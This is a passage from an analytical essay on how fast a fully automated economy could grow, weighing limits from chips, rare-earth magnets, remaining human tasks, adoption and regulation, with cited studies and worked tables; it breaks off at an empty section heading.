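Chip sales have grown much faster than chip production. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts the market's growth at only 11% in constant dollars and attributes most of the increase in revenue to higher prices. At that growth rate, output would take more than six years to double. *The Chip Insider* also describes growth in chipmaking equipment as low, which suggests capacity may also grow slowly. Bain's *Technology Report* warned in 2024 that a rise in demand of about 20% would probably be enough to cause a shortage.

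### Would chips be the first limit?

A commenter on Part 1 of Binder's series argued that advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. The commenter thought the outcome would depend on whether massive spending could overcome these difficulties, and that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Even so, the commenter did not expect chips to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

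Binder (djbinder) replied that chips are too small a share of total capital to limit the maximum growth rate, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip plants at once. He also doubted that chips would limit the transition, but admitted he had not investigated this in detail and that a shortage could be hidden inside a larger industry in his model. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* did not settle whether chips would be a limit, because it groups them with computers and other electronics, and its discussion of how fast industries grow covers machinery, metals, construction and utilities.

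The dispute depends heavily on how much computing a robot needs, but the commenter gave no figure for this. Binder assumes 0.23 quadrillion operations a second for each worker replaced. Each of his robots replaces four workers, so it needs about 0.9 quadrillion, and a server with eight AI chips can control about 32 robots. He conceded that chips could slow growth considerably if AI needed a thousand times as much computing, though he expected the cost to fall quickly.

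These assumptions can be tested against Patel's forecast that lithography machines will become the final limit on AI computing by 2030, at about 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year. The table applies Binder's figures of $425,000 and 12 kilowatts per server to that forecast and to the 20 million robots that his transition model reaches in about four years.

| Computing per robot | Cost of computing for 20 million robots | New robots a year that 200 gigawatts could control |
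|---|---|---|
| Binder's figure | $260 billion | 540 million |
| 10 times as much | $2.6 trillion | 54 million |
| 100 times as much | $26 trillion | 5.4 million |
| 1,000 times as much | $260 trillion | 540,000 |

At Binder's figure, the computing for 20 million robots would cost about a third of what the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026. At a hundred times his figure, it would cost about three-quarters of the $34 trillion of business capital and public infrastructure in his US data. Chips would then limit robot production about as tightly as reducers might by 2030. These calculations leave out the AI that would replace office workers, engineers and managers, which would need many of the same chips. But chips should become more efficient by 2030, so each gigawatt would be enough to control more robots than the table shows.

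Robots also need simpler chips to run their motors and sensors. Another commenter pointed out that factories can make these without extreme-ultraviolet machines, so production should be easier to expand. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* reports that AI chips take up only a small part of the industry's manufacturing capacity. Manufacturers could therefore shift some capacity from other products to AI chips, although buyers of phones and PCs would pay more, as with memory.

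In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify a shortage of skilled people as the main constraint on chipmaking up to 2034, though they still consider a significant expansion plausible. Full automation would remove that constraint once AI had learned the necessary know-how, but it would not immediately produce more lithography machines.

Binder's argument is convincing for an economy that already has enough chip plants. The commenter's concern is stronger for the first few years, when the number of lithography machines and memory plants is nearly fixed. During those years, chips could run short before energy if robots need much more computing than Binder assumes.

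### Rare-earth magnets and export controls

The small, powerful motors in robot joints usually contain permanent magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth element. Magnets that must work at high temperatures also contain 2–4% dysprosium, another rare earth. There is enough of both in the ground, but they occur mixed with other rare earths that have few buyers. To get one extra tonne of dysprosium, miners may have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of the others, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

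China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, and most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. According to its customs data, magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford shut its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month because it ran out of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan.

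Magnet exports had recovered by August 2025. China announced wider controls in October, then, after a truce with Washington, suspended them for a year but kept the April licence requirements. It also restricts exports of other minerals to the United States, of which the USGS lists 14, from antimony to tungsten.

The effect on robot makers is harder to measure. Elon Musk said in April 2025 that the magnet controls were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus, but Tesla has not published how many fewer robots it built as a result. Chinese companies ship more than 97% of the world's humanoids and can buy magnets in China. The controls therefore probably affected where robots were built more than how many were built worldwide.

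Even such a cheap part can stop production. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $30,000 robot contains $200 worth of magnets. If their price rose tenfold, the robot would cost only 6% more. If the magnets did not arrive, the factory could not finish the robot, so each missing dollar's worth of magnets would hold up $150 worth of robots. Binder's model leaves out foreign trade, so it can't show the effect of a country refusing to sell.

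Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, so a motor that uses them must be much bigger and heavier to do the same job. That would be acceptable in many factory machines, but a humanoid's arms and legs would have to carry the extra weight, and engineers would need time to redesign them.

### How long it takes to replace a supplier

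Japan has been trying to replace Chinese rare earths since 2010, when China held back shipments during a dispute over islands. The Japanese government helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and manufacturers found ways to use less of the rare earth dysprosium. More than ten years later, Japan still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. This was partly because Chinese supplies resumed and were cheaper, so replacing them in an emergency would probably take less time than Japan's experience suggests.

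The United States has since offered much stronger incentives. In July 2025 its Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the American producer MP Materials, guarantee it a minimum price and find buyers for all the magnets from a large new plant. Even with those guarantees, the company did not expect to start commissioning the plant until 2028.

Lithography machines would take longer. ASML delivered its first experimental extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a prototype that could generate the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. *The Semiconductor Supercycle* is therefore premature in claiming that Chinese laboratories have broken the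 Western monopoly by copying parts of the technology.

Manufacturers can protect themselves by stockpiling. Magnets for ten million of the robots in the example would cost $2 billion, a small sum for an industry of that size. But if robot production doubled every year, a stock equal to ten years of current use would last only three years, about as long as MP Materials needs to start up its new plant.

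## Better production methods and the upper limits on speed

The estimate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year assumes no changes in production methods, even small ones such as redesigning a robot's motors to avoid rare-earth magnets. In the third part of his series, Binder estimates that if industries could replace their 2017 methods with others that firms use now or used in the past, the maximum growth rate would be between 1 and 2 per year, which means doubling in four to eight months.

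### Changing how existing industries work

Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.68, which already assumes round-the-clock operation and construction as fast as the best on record. He is most confident about the gains from cutting spending on things that only people need. An automated mine, for example, doesn't need staff lunches, a payroll department or a head office. He went through the input-output tables line by line, removing offices and shops entirely and taking 10% off the cost of vehicles and factory buildings because they would no longer need driver's cabs, toilets or changing rooms. These cuts raise the growth rate to 0.88, with the largest savings coming from office and commercial buildings. Some of the cuts are guesses, because a firm run by AI would still need some legal work and accounting.

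Better management adds less. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of this gap, since the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. That would make the average factory a little over 10% more productive, much less than the threefold gain that Forethought expects from better-run organisations. He also assumes that half of the improvement comes from saving labour, which would be worth less because labour would already be cheap.

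Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. In an invented example, a $100 pump lasts 30 years and a $60 pump lasts five. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable pump costs about $8 a year ($5 in interest and $3 in wear), while the cheap one costs $15. In an economy growing by 70% a year, the money tied up in a pump could have earned 70% elsewhere. The durable pump then costs about $73 a year and the cheap one $54, so the cheap one is better.

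On its own, this change would raise growth from 0.68 to nearly 0.85, and about half the gain would come from cheaper industrial and commercial buildings. But Binder is unsure how far engineers could take it, because foundations must still support their loads and cables must still carry their current. He took the limits for each type of equipment from the AI model Claude, and no measurements support them.

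He is also unsure of his estimate for replacing machinery with labour. He calculates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replace, so a firm might choose several robots with simple tools over one expensive automated line. How far firms would go depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily they switch between labour and capital when relative prices change. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the price of labour fell to 8% of its old level, firms would use 3.5 times as much labour per unit of capital. Economists have estimated this elasticity from small differences in wages, and their estimates may not hold for a fall this large.

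Old statistics are better evidence because they describe factories that actually operated. American firms have spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also raises the capital needed per tonne of steel. As a result, the maximum growth rate with free labour, calculated from each period's tables, has more than halved since 1947.

Binder found 97 goods that he could compare across at least some of the years 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. For each good, a computer program chose the year whose production method allowed the fastest growth. Choosing a year means using its whole set of inputs, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses construction methods and law firms from 1972. The program mostly chose the oldest years for heavy industrial goods and 1987 for machinery. Binder is most confident about goods measured in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours.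 For many others, he had to compare sales adjusted for inflation, which may hide changes in the product.

| Methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods, without offices and services for staff | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, plus better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without offices and services for staff | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
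| Older methods for all 97 goods, without offices and services for staff, plus better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The lower half of Binder's range is therefore much better supported than the upper half. The results with older methods also depend heavily on assumptions about timber supply. He assumes that loggers cut existing forests and that wood reaches its users after about 90 days. If wood took a year to reach them, growth would be 0.15 to 0.45 lower, and most trees take far longer than a year to grow. Some of the capital that steelworks have added since 1947 controls pollution, so part of the gain from returning to older methods would come from polluting more.

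None of these rates allows for consumption or poorer ores. If people consumed as much as in Binder's Ramsey calculation, growth rates of 1 to 2 a year would fall to 0.6 to 1.3, and the economy would double every 7 to 14 months. Energy also limits growth, since an economy running only on today's solar plants could not grow faster than about 1 a year.

### Learning curves

Production also becomes cheaper with practice, which Binder's calculation leaves out. A learning curve describes how much unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 21%, three doublings halve it. Forethought argues that halving the cost of robots and other machines would double their growth rate, since the same effort would produce twice as many. The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took a year and nothing else slowed them down.

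| Doublings needed to halve cost | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 84 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 58 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 47 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 24 months |

If the doubling time halved for every three doublings, the economy would grow to 128 times its original size in just under four years, instead of the seven it would take at a constant doubling time. If the pattern continued, the economy would become infinitely large in less than another year. That is impossible, so at some point learning must slow down or something other than cost must limit growth. Construction time would probably become the limit early on.

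Forethought collected learning rates from several industries:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The robot figure deserves little weight because it comes from ARK Invest, which runs a fund for robotics shares and did not provide the raw data. Forethought also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year. If humanoid output was doubling every six months at the time, as the trend since 2022 suggests, costs were halving with about every 2.7 doublings of output. Forethought settles on one to five doublings of output for each halving of cost.

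In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the cost of robots has little effect on the growth rate, so cheaper robots alone would hardly speed up the whole economy. The table of accelerating doublings therefore applies only if buildings, machinery and power supply become cheaper at the same pace. Forethought acknowledges that any type of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

It is also unclear whether production itself causes the learning. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013), which supplied four of the sector rates, tested several rules for predicting the costs of 62 technologies. A rule based on cumulative production did best, but one based only on elapsed time did almost as well. Output of most of these technologies had grown at a fairly steady rate, so the two rules gave similar predictions. In an economy that went through seven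 doublings in four years, the predictions would differ greatly, because costs would fall by seven doublings' worth if production drives learning but by only four years' worth if learning depends on time.

Larger orders made wartime aircraft plants more productive, which is some evidence that the amount produced affects productivity. If the effect Ilzetzki measured in these plants held for much larger increases in orders, costs would halve after about three doublings.

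Research may matter more than either production or time. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, and Forethought notes that they are based on doublings of research spending, not of units produced. That probably explains a discrepancy that a commenter on Forethought's post pointed out. The commenter had read that chip costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of production, which would halve them after two or three doublings, not 0.2. Both figures can be right, because chip output has grown much faster than chip research.

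Forethought assumes that research would double each time the number of robots doubles, because twice as many robots could gather twice as much data and run twice as many experiments. AI researchers might multiply faster than robots, in which case costs could fall sooner. Another commenter expected superintelligent AI to need fewer doublings for each halving of cost. But some experiments, such as testing whether a new coating survives a year outdoors, take time however clever the researcher is.

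### Machines that copy themselves

Doubling times of about seven months or longer rely mainly on methods that American factories have used, although never with a robot workforce. Doubling times of four to seven months also depend on engineering guesses about equipment. Doubling times much shorter than four months would need machines that nobody has built.

Engineers have designed machines that would copy themselves, but no machine has yet made all its own parts from raw materials. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), a NASA study from 1980, describes a 100-tonne factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil and use solar power to copy itself in a year. The design gave little attention to making electronics, which are among the hardest parts to produce. Robert Freitas, one of the study's editors, and Ralph Merkle later surveyed self-copying machines of every size in *Kinematic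 Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

Smaller machines might copy themselves faster. A cutting tool moving at its usual speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. The engineer who estimated that a machine shop would take a year to duplicate its own equipment also considered a shop with every dimension cut to one-fifth, running day and night with shorter-lived equipment. He calculated that it could duplicate itself in about five weeks. This is a rough calculation, and he noted that ovens and electric motors do not speed up in the same way. Each finished part would also have only 1/125 of the usual mass, so the tiny factories would eventually have to build larger ones.

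Forethought bases its upper limit on speed on how fast animals reproduce. In good conditions, fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. Bacteria double faster, but Forethought considers them too simple to go on to build complex machinery. A commenter on Forethought's post objected that animals show these speeds are possible but don't establish a maximum, and that superintelligent AI might design something better.

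Forethought also tried to derive these speeds from learning curves. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each used as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. As the number of robots grew to that level, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the learning rate. The last result is absurd, so an extrapolation this long can establish little.

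A better test is to compare the energy needed to make a kilogram of equipment with the power that the equipment handles. A critic of Forethought's analysis put these at about 100 megajoules and 1 to 10 watts per kilogram for industry as a whole. At that power, equipment takes between about four months and just over three years to handle the energy needed to replace it. The critic estimated that animals need only about 1 megajoule per kilogram because their food already contains the complex molecules they need, which would shorten the time to between one and twelve days at the same power. On this view, fruit flies multiply quickly mainly because they start with these molecules instead of raw materials such as ore.

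Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a partial counterexample. It builds itself from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts, yet can double in 1.5 to 4.5 days. The critic replied that duckweed takes its materials from air and water, while industry has to extract metals from solid rock, which uses much more energy. Duckweed also needs almost no supporting structure.

The critic's power figure is not a physical limit. Binder's proposed solar film is light enough to deliver roughly 260 watts per kilogram, so his power system could produce as much energy in about ten days as it took to build. No comparable design exists for machine tools or chip plants, so the fast doubling times apply only to part of an economy.

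The most speculative possibility is nanotechnology, which Forethought uses to mean molecular-scale machines that could build almost anything. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a manufacturing system that could in theory produce its own mass in about an hour. It would start from a prepared chemical feedstock, so larger plants would first have to collect and purify the ingredients. Once the tiny machines had multiplied into a thick layer, heat could escape and materials could enter only through its surface, as with one large machine. An economy built this way could therefore double no faster than its feedstock plants and power supply, even if its smallest machines could copy themselves in an hour.

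## Tasks left to people, adoption and political consent

All the doubling times of about a year or less assume full automation. If people still had to do a few essential tasks, those tasks could hold back everything else, as the human inspectors did in the two-good economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to this idea.

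### How the slowest task limits output

Suppose a factory has 20 workers, each doing a different task on every pump it makes. Machines take over 19 of the tasks and do them instantly at no cost. If the last worker carries on at the same pace, the factory makes no more pumps than before. Economists call a task that limits output in this way a weak link.

Most work is less rigid than this. The elasticity of substitution between two tasks, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra work on one can make up for less work on the other. At σ = 0, as in the pump factory, extra work on one can't make up for any loss of the other. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would make total output unlimited.

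The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens for values in between. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a share s of the economy's work, measured by its cost, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Work that machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
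| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, unlimited free AI labour for every job done at a computer would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

Jones and Tonetti support the low value with the history of computing. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to owners of information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other things, firms would have spent more on it as it got cheaper. They also cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which in their model is higher than the elasticity between tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses 0.45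 to 0.87. The bottom row of the table shows how much the results depend on this choice, and nobody has measured σ in an economy where machines do 95% of the work.

### Whether workers can move to the remaining tasks

The formula leaves out the workers whose jobs disappear. If they all moved to the 5% of work that machines couldn't do, 20 times as many people would be doing it, and output would be 20 times what the formula gives.

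| σ | Output if workers stay out of the remaining tasks | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder uses this argument against weak links. He says that if people must still do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold, or about 4.3 doublings, before it needed more workers. This matches the top row, so he is making the most pessimistic assumption about substitution and the most optimistic one about workers.

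In Erdil and Besiroglu's most pessimistic case, people keep a quarter of all tasks and σ is one-third. They calculate that output still rises eightfold, but this also depends on workers moving to the tasks that people keep. If the workers don't move, output only doubles.

Moving that many people would be hard at the speeds Binder has in mind. If output doubled every year, the remaining tasks would need 10% of the workforce after one year, 20% after two, 40% after three and 80% after four. In the fourth year, 40% of the workforce would have to change jobs. If only a quarter of the displaced workers could learn the remaining tasks, output would grow less than sixfold (about 2.5 doublings) before labour ran short. If only a tenth could, it would grow slightly less than threefold.

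American aircraft makers increased their workforce about 21-fold in the four years to December 1943, which shows that workers can move into an industry on this scale when firms can teach the work in weeks. Peacetime evidence is less encouraging. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs still earned about 25% less several years later. But those layoffs came in the early 1980s, when few local employers were hiring. An industrial boom would give firms a much stronger reason to train people.

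The kind of tasks left to people affects the pace of expansion more than the number of tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may do for decades, including calming a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Expanding the stock of factories requires hardly any of these tasks. But if machines could not bring a new chip plant up to good yields, expansion would depend on the few people who can. Their number would not grow quickly, even if twenty million former drivers and clerks were available for other work.

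Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks before the twentyfold growth runs out. The incentive would be strong, because when tasks are complements, each one that remains becomes more valuable as the others get cheaper. Automating the last tasks would therefore be more profitable than automating the first ones was.

### Cheap goods and expensive services

Human services would also become expensive relative to goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a haircut and a chair cost the same. If automated factories cut the cost of chairs by 95%, a haircut would cost as much as 20 chairs. People already have enough chairs, so they would spend more of their income on haircuts, childcare and music lessons, which barbers, nannies and teachers can't supply much faster than before.

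GDP growth would then slow even if factories kept doubling their output. If goods made up only 10% of spending, doubling their quantity in a year would add only about ten percentage points to growth. A forecast of modest GDP growth can therefore be correct even if the economy builds twice as many power stations and tanks each year as the year before.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a preference for human workers would hold GDP back much. They think people would insist on a human for only 5–10% of today's tasks and that GDP could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. That result assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.7 and workers who move freely between tasks, and it applies the formula far beyond anything economists have observed.

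### What the growth models assume

The best-known low forecast is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of American work and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that fifth within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early language models suggested that AI would cut the cost of this work by about 14.4%, so productivity would rise by 4.6% of 14.4%, or 0.66%, over the decade.

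Binder objects that Acemoglu's method keeps AI at its 2023 level for ten years. The method also leaves out robots that build robots, so its results can't be used to contradict an estimate of what full automation would do. Even for present-day AI, the results are sensitive to the inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and arrived at a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

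Jones and Tonetti's own simulations are harder to dismiss because they let machines take over research as well as production. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers do, their estimate for American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are just 13% richer than on the old trend. In the other version, the gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, as it has been in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every essential task, income becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model is no longer usable.

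The slow version depends on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimated this by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call the estimate a "heroic measurement" and mark the paper as preliminary. If tasks moved to machines at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap of 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1.

Both versions also fix investment in new capital at 20% of GDP, whereas Binder expects competition to push the share much higher. Coey adds that research in the model raises productivity by the same process in every task, while real firms would direct it at the bottlenecks. He suggests adding digital workers whose number rises with investment, but he has not built such a model and admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

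Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the largest gains also come at the end, but they doubt that the wait would exceed 30 to 40 years.

In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation", Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by at least 30% a year. They consider five unlikely to prevent it: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that firms can't trust, and faulty statistics. They consider the other four, including physical limits and a preference for human services, very unlikely to prevent it. Even so, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming AI can do nearly all work.

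These judgements are consistent because small risks add up. If each of the five unlikely obstacles had a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth, each of the other four had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance of avoiding all nine would be 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles tend to occur together, which raises that figure. The Foundation for American Innovation calls their review useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods. That is fair, since the ratings are opinions informed by models.

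Their main argument for acceleration is that more output pays for more research, which raises output again. By their figures, doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. Growth therefore speeds up as long as doubling all the machines, robots and computers multiplies output by more than 2^0.68, or about 1.6. Binder's calculation assumes that output doubles.

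Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to several linked fields of research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, growth explodes only if the combined feedback between the fields is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns. For example, better chips speed up software research and better software helps to design chips, so the two might sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. Binder's doubling every year needs no research, so growth could still be fast if this condition failed, but it could not keep accelerating.

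### How long firms take to change

Even if machines could do every task, firms would still have to buy them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread, even if the models improve quickly. Developers first have to turn a model into dependable products, and then organisations have to change their jobs, rules and habits. Organisations also want long trials where mistakes are dangerous.

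New technologies have mostly spread slowly. After the first central power stations opened, American factories took about four decades to get half their mechanical power from electric motors. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, although the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

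Binder replies that AI workers would arrive more like skilled immigrants than like railways, and that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the second point by noting that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Trying a chatbot also requires no new building or equipment, so its spread is weak evidence of how fast factories would install robots.

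Adoption can be slow because a new machine is not yet worth buying. American farmers took about half a century to replace horses with tractors. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, show that this was roughly the pace to expect from well-informed farmers, because early tractors were poor and farm labour was cheap. Firms moved faster when the advantage was large from the start. American railways replaced nearly all their steam locomotives with diesels between the end of the Second World War and 1960. A diesel could pull existing trains on existing track, while a factory had to change its whole layout to get the full benefit of electric motors. Robots that fit into today's workplaces would probably spread more like diesels than like electric motors.

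An industrial build-out also doesn't require the average firm to change. New automated firms that started with 1% of output and grew by 60% a year would match the rest of today's economy in under a decade, even if established companies bought no robots.

This works only if the newcomers can automate their whole supply chain. If their only source of bearings is an old firm with human workers and a full order book, they can grow no faster than that firm. Binder calls a few years of diffusion a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. He is right when it comes to predicting the date of the build-out, but a ten-year wait for the slowest essential supplier would affect its pace once it starts more than almost anything in his growth model.

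### Permission from neighbours, unions and regulators

Firms that want to build may not get permission. Data centres have already met strong local opposition in the United States. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The combined $64 billion is small compared with the $410 billion that the four largest technology companies invested in 2025.

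Some of the blocked projects will go elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, developers turned to the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. Binder argues that if one American state kept robots out, the factories would likewise open in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits.

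Ports, mines and power lines are harder to move than factories. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, partly over automation. Their new contract, which runs until 2030, rules out fully automated terminals. A company that imports through New York can't avoid this by unloading in a friendlier inland state. Opponents therefore have the most power over the things factories depend on, and a country could welcome robot factories but still lack the grid connections to run them.

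Safety regulators can also stop a product after it has gone on sale. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and continued to expand. But if millions of robots ran the same software, a fault in it might lead regulators to stop them all at once.

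Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments might also restrict the AI itself by limiting large training runs, requiring human supervision in places such as hospitals, or barring developers from using copyrighted data. Limits on training would weaken with time, because better algorithms need less computing for the same result. On the estimates they cite, the computing needed halves every 9 to 16 months, so after five years a developer could match today's systems with between 1/100 and 1/13 of the computing. The plants needed to make steel and robots don't shrink like this, so a government could enforce limits on them for longer.

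### Would rivalry defeat restraint?

Binder doubts that restraint would last, mainly because states compete. If the United States gave up automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country, and he concludes that "someone would say yes" to them.

Erdil and Besiroglu draw a parallel with Britain, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting key machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans as futile. This is good evidence that valuable technology spreads despite attempts to contain it, but weaker evidence about whether countries would limit their own use of it, because Britain was trying to keep the machines for itself and the countries that received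 them wanted them.

How much a country loses by waiting depends on the type of growth. If every automated economy grows at the same constant rate, the leader's economy stays larger than a late starter's by a fixed ratio. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, that ratio keeps increasing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether, in this second case, a leader could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone.

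Suppose two trading blocs with 60% and 40% of world output don't trade with each other, and each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its size. The larger bloc will have 86% of world output by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

A country would need more than half of world output to do this alone, because with less, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Forethought points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%.

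The leader would also have to keep its technology to itself, which Forethought considers the most serious difficulty. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by directing those foreign factories and workers, so German manufacturers, for example, would build the new robots and learn how they work. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid very profitable sales and accept slower growth for a time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would become rare once AI systems, rather than people, held the secrets. That might protect software, but a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart.

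Forethought calls the argument speculative. Governments may act on it anyway, because even the fear of being outgrown gives a state a reason to start early. Authoritarian states may also find it easier to override local objections. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether such states could lose the race to AGI but still win the race for industrial dominance.

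States have sometimes refused technology that their rivals used. American farmers plant more than 90% of their maize and soybean land with genetically modified varieties, but the European Union has allowed almost no such crops to be grown for over 25 years. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in April 2023, while France kept most of its reactors. Neither refusal put security at risk, and substitutes were available in both cases. European farmers, for instance, feed their animals imported modified soybeans. These examples show that voters can keep out a moderately profitable technology for decades. A country that refused to double its industry every year would be giving up far more.

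Nuclear weapons are a closer match, because a state that goes without them can lose its independence. Arms control has worked better than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. They treat it as the most likely model for AI regulation but stress that it has failed to stop proliferation. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. Many states that could have built one accepted an ally's protection instead, and inspectors could concentrate on the few kinds of plant that make bomb material.

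Robots have no ingredient as distinctive as the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and a country that gave them up would lose income as well as weapons. Advanced chips come closest, because only one company makes the lithography machines they require, and the United States and its allies already restrict exports of both chips and machines to China. This small group of governments can therefore slow other countries down, but its members can't use the same controls to restrain one another.

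## How visible a large build-out would be

Governments can restrain or match a rival's industrial build-out only if they notice it in time. Factories need land, power, machinery and staff, all of which outsiders can observe to some degree.

### What a robot industry would leave to observe

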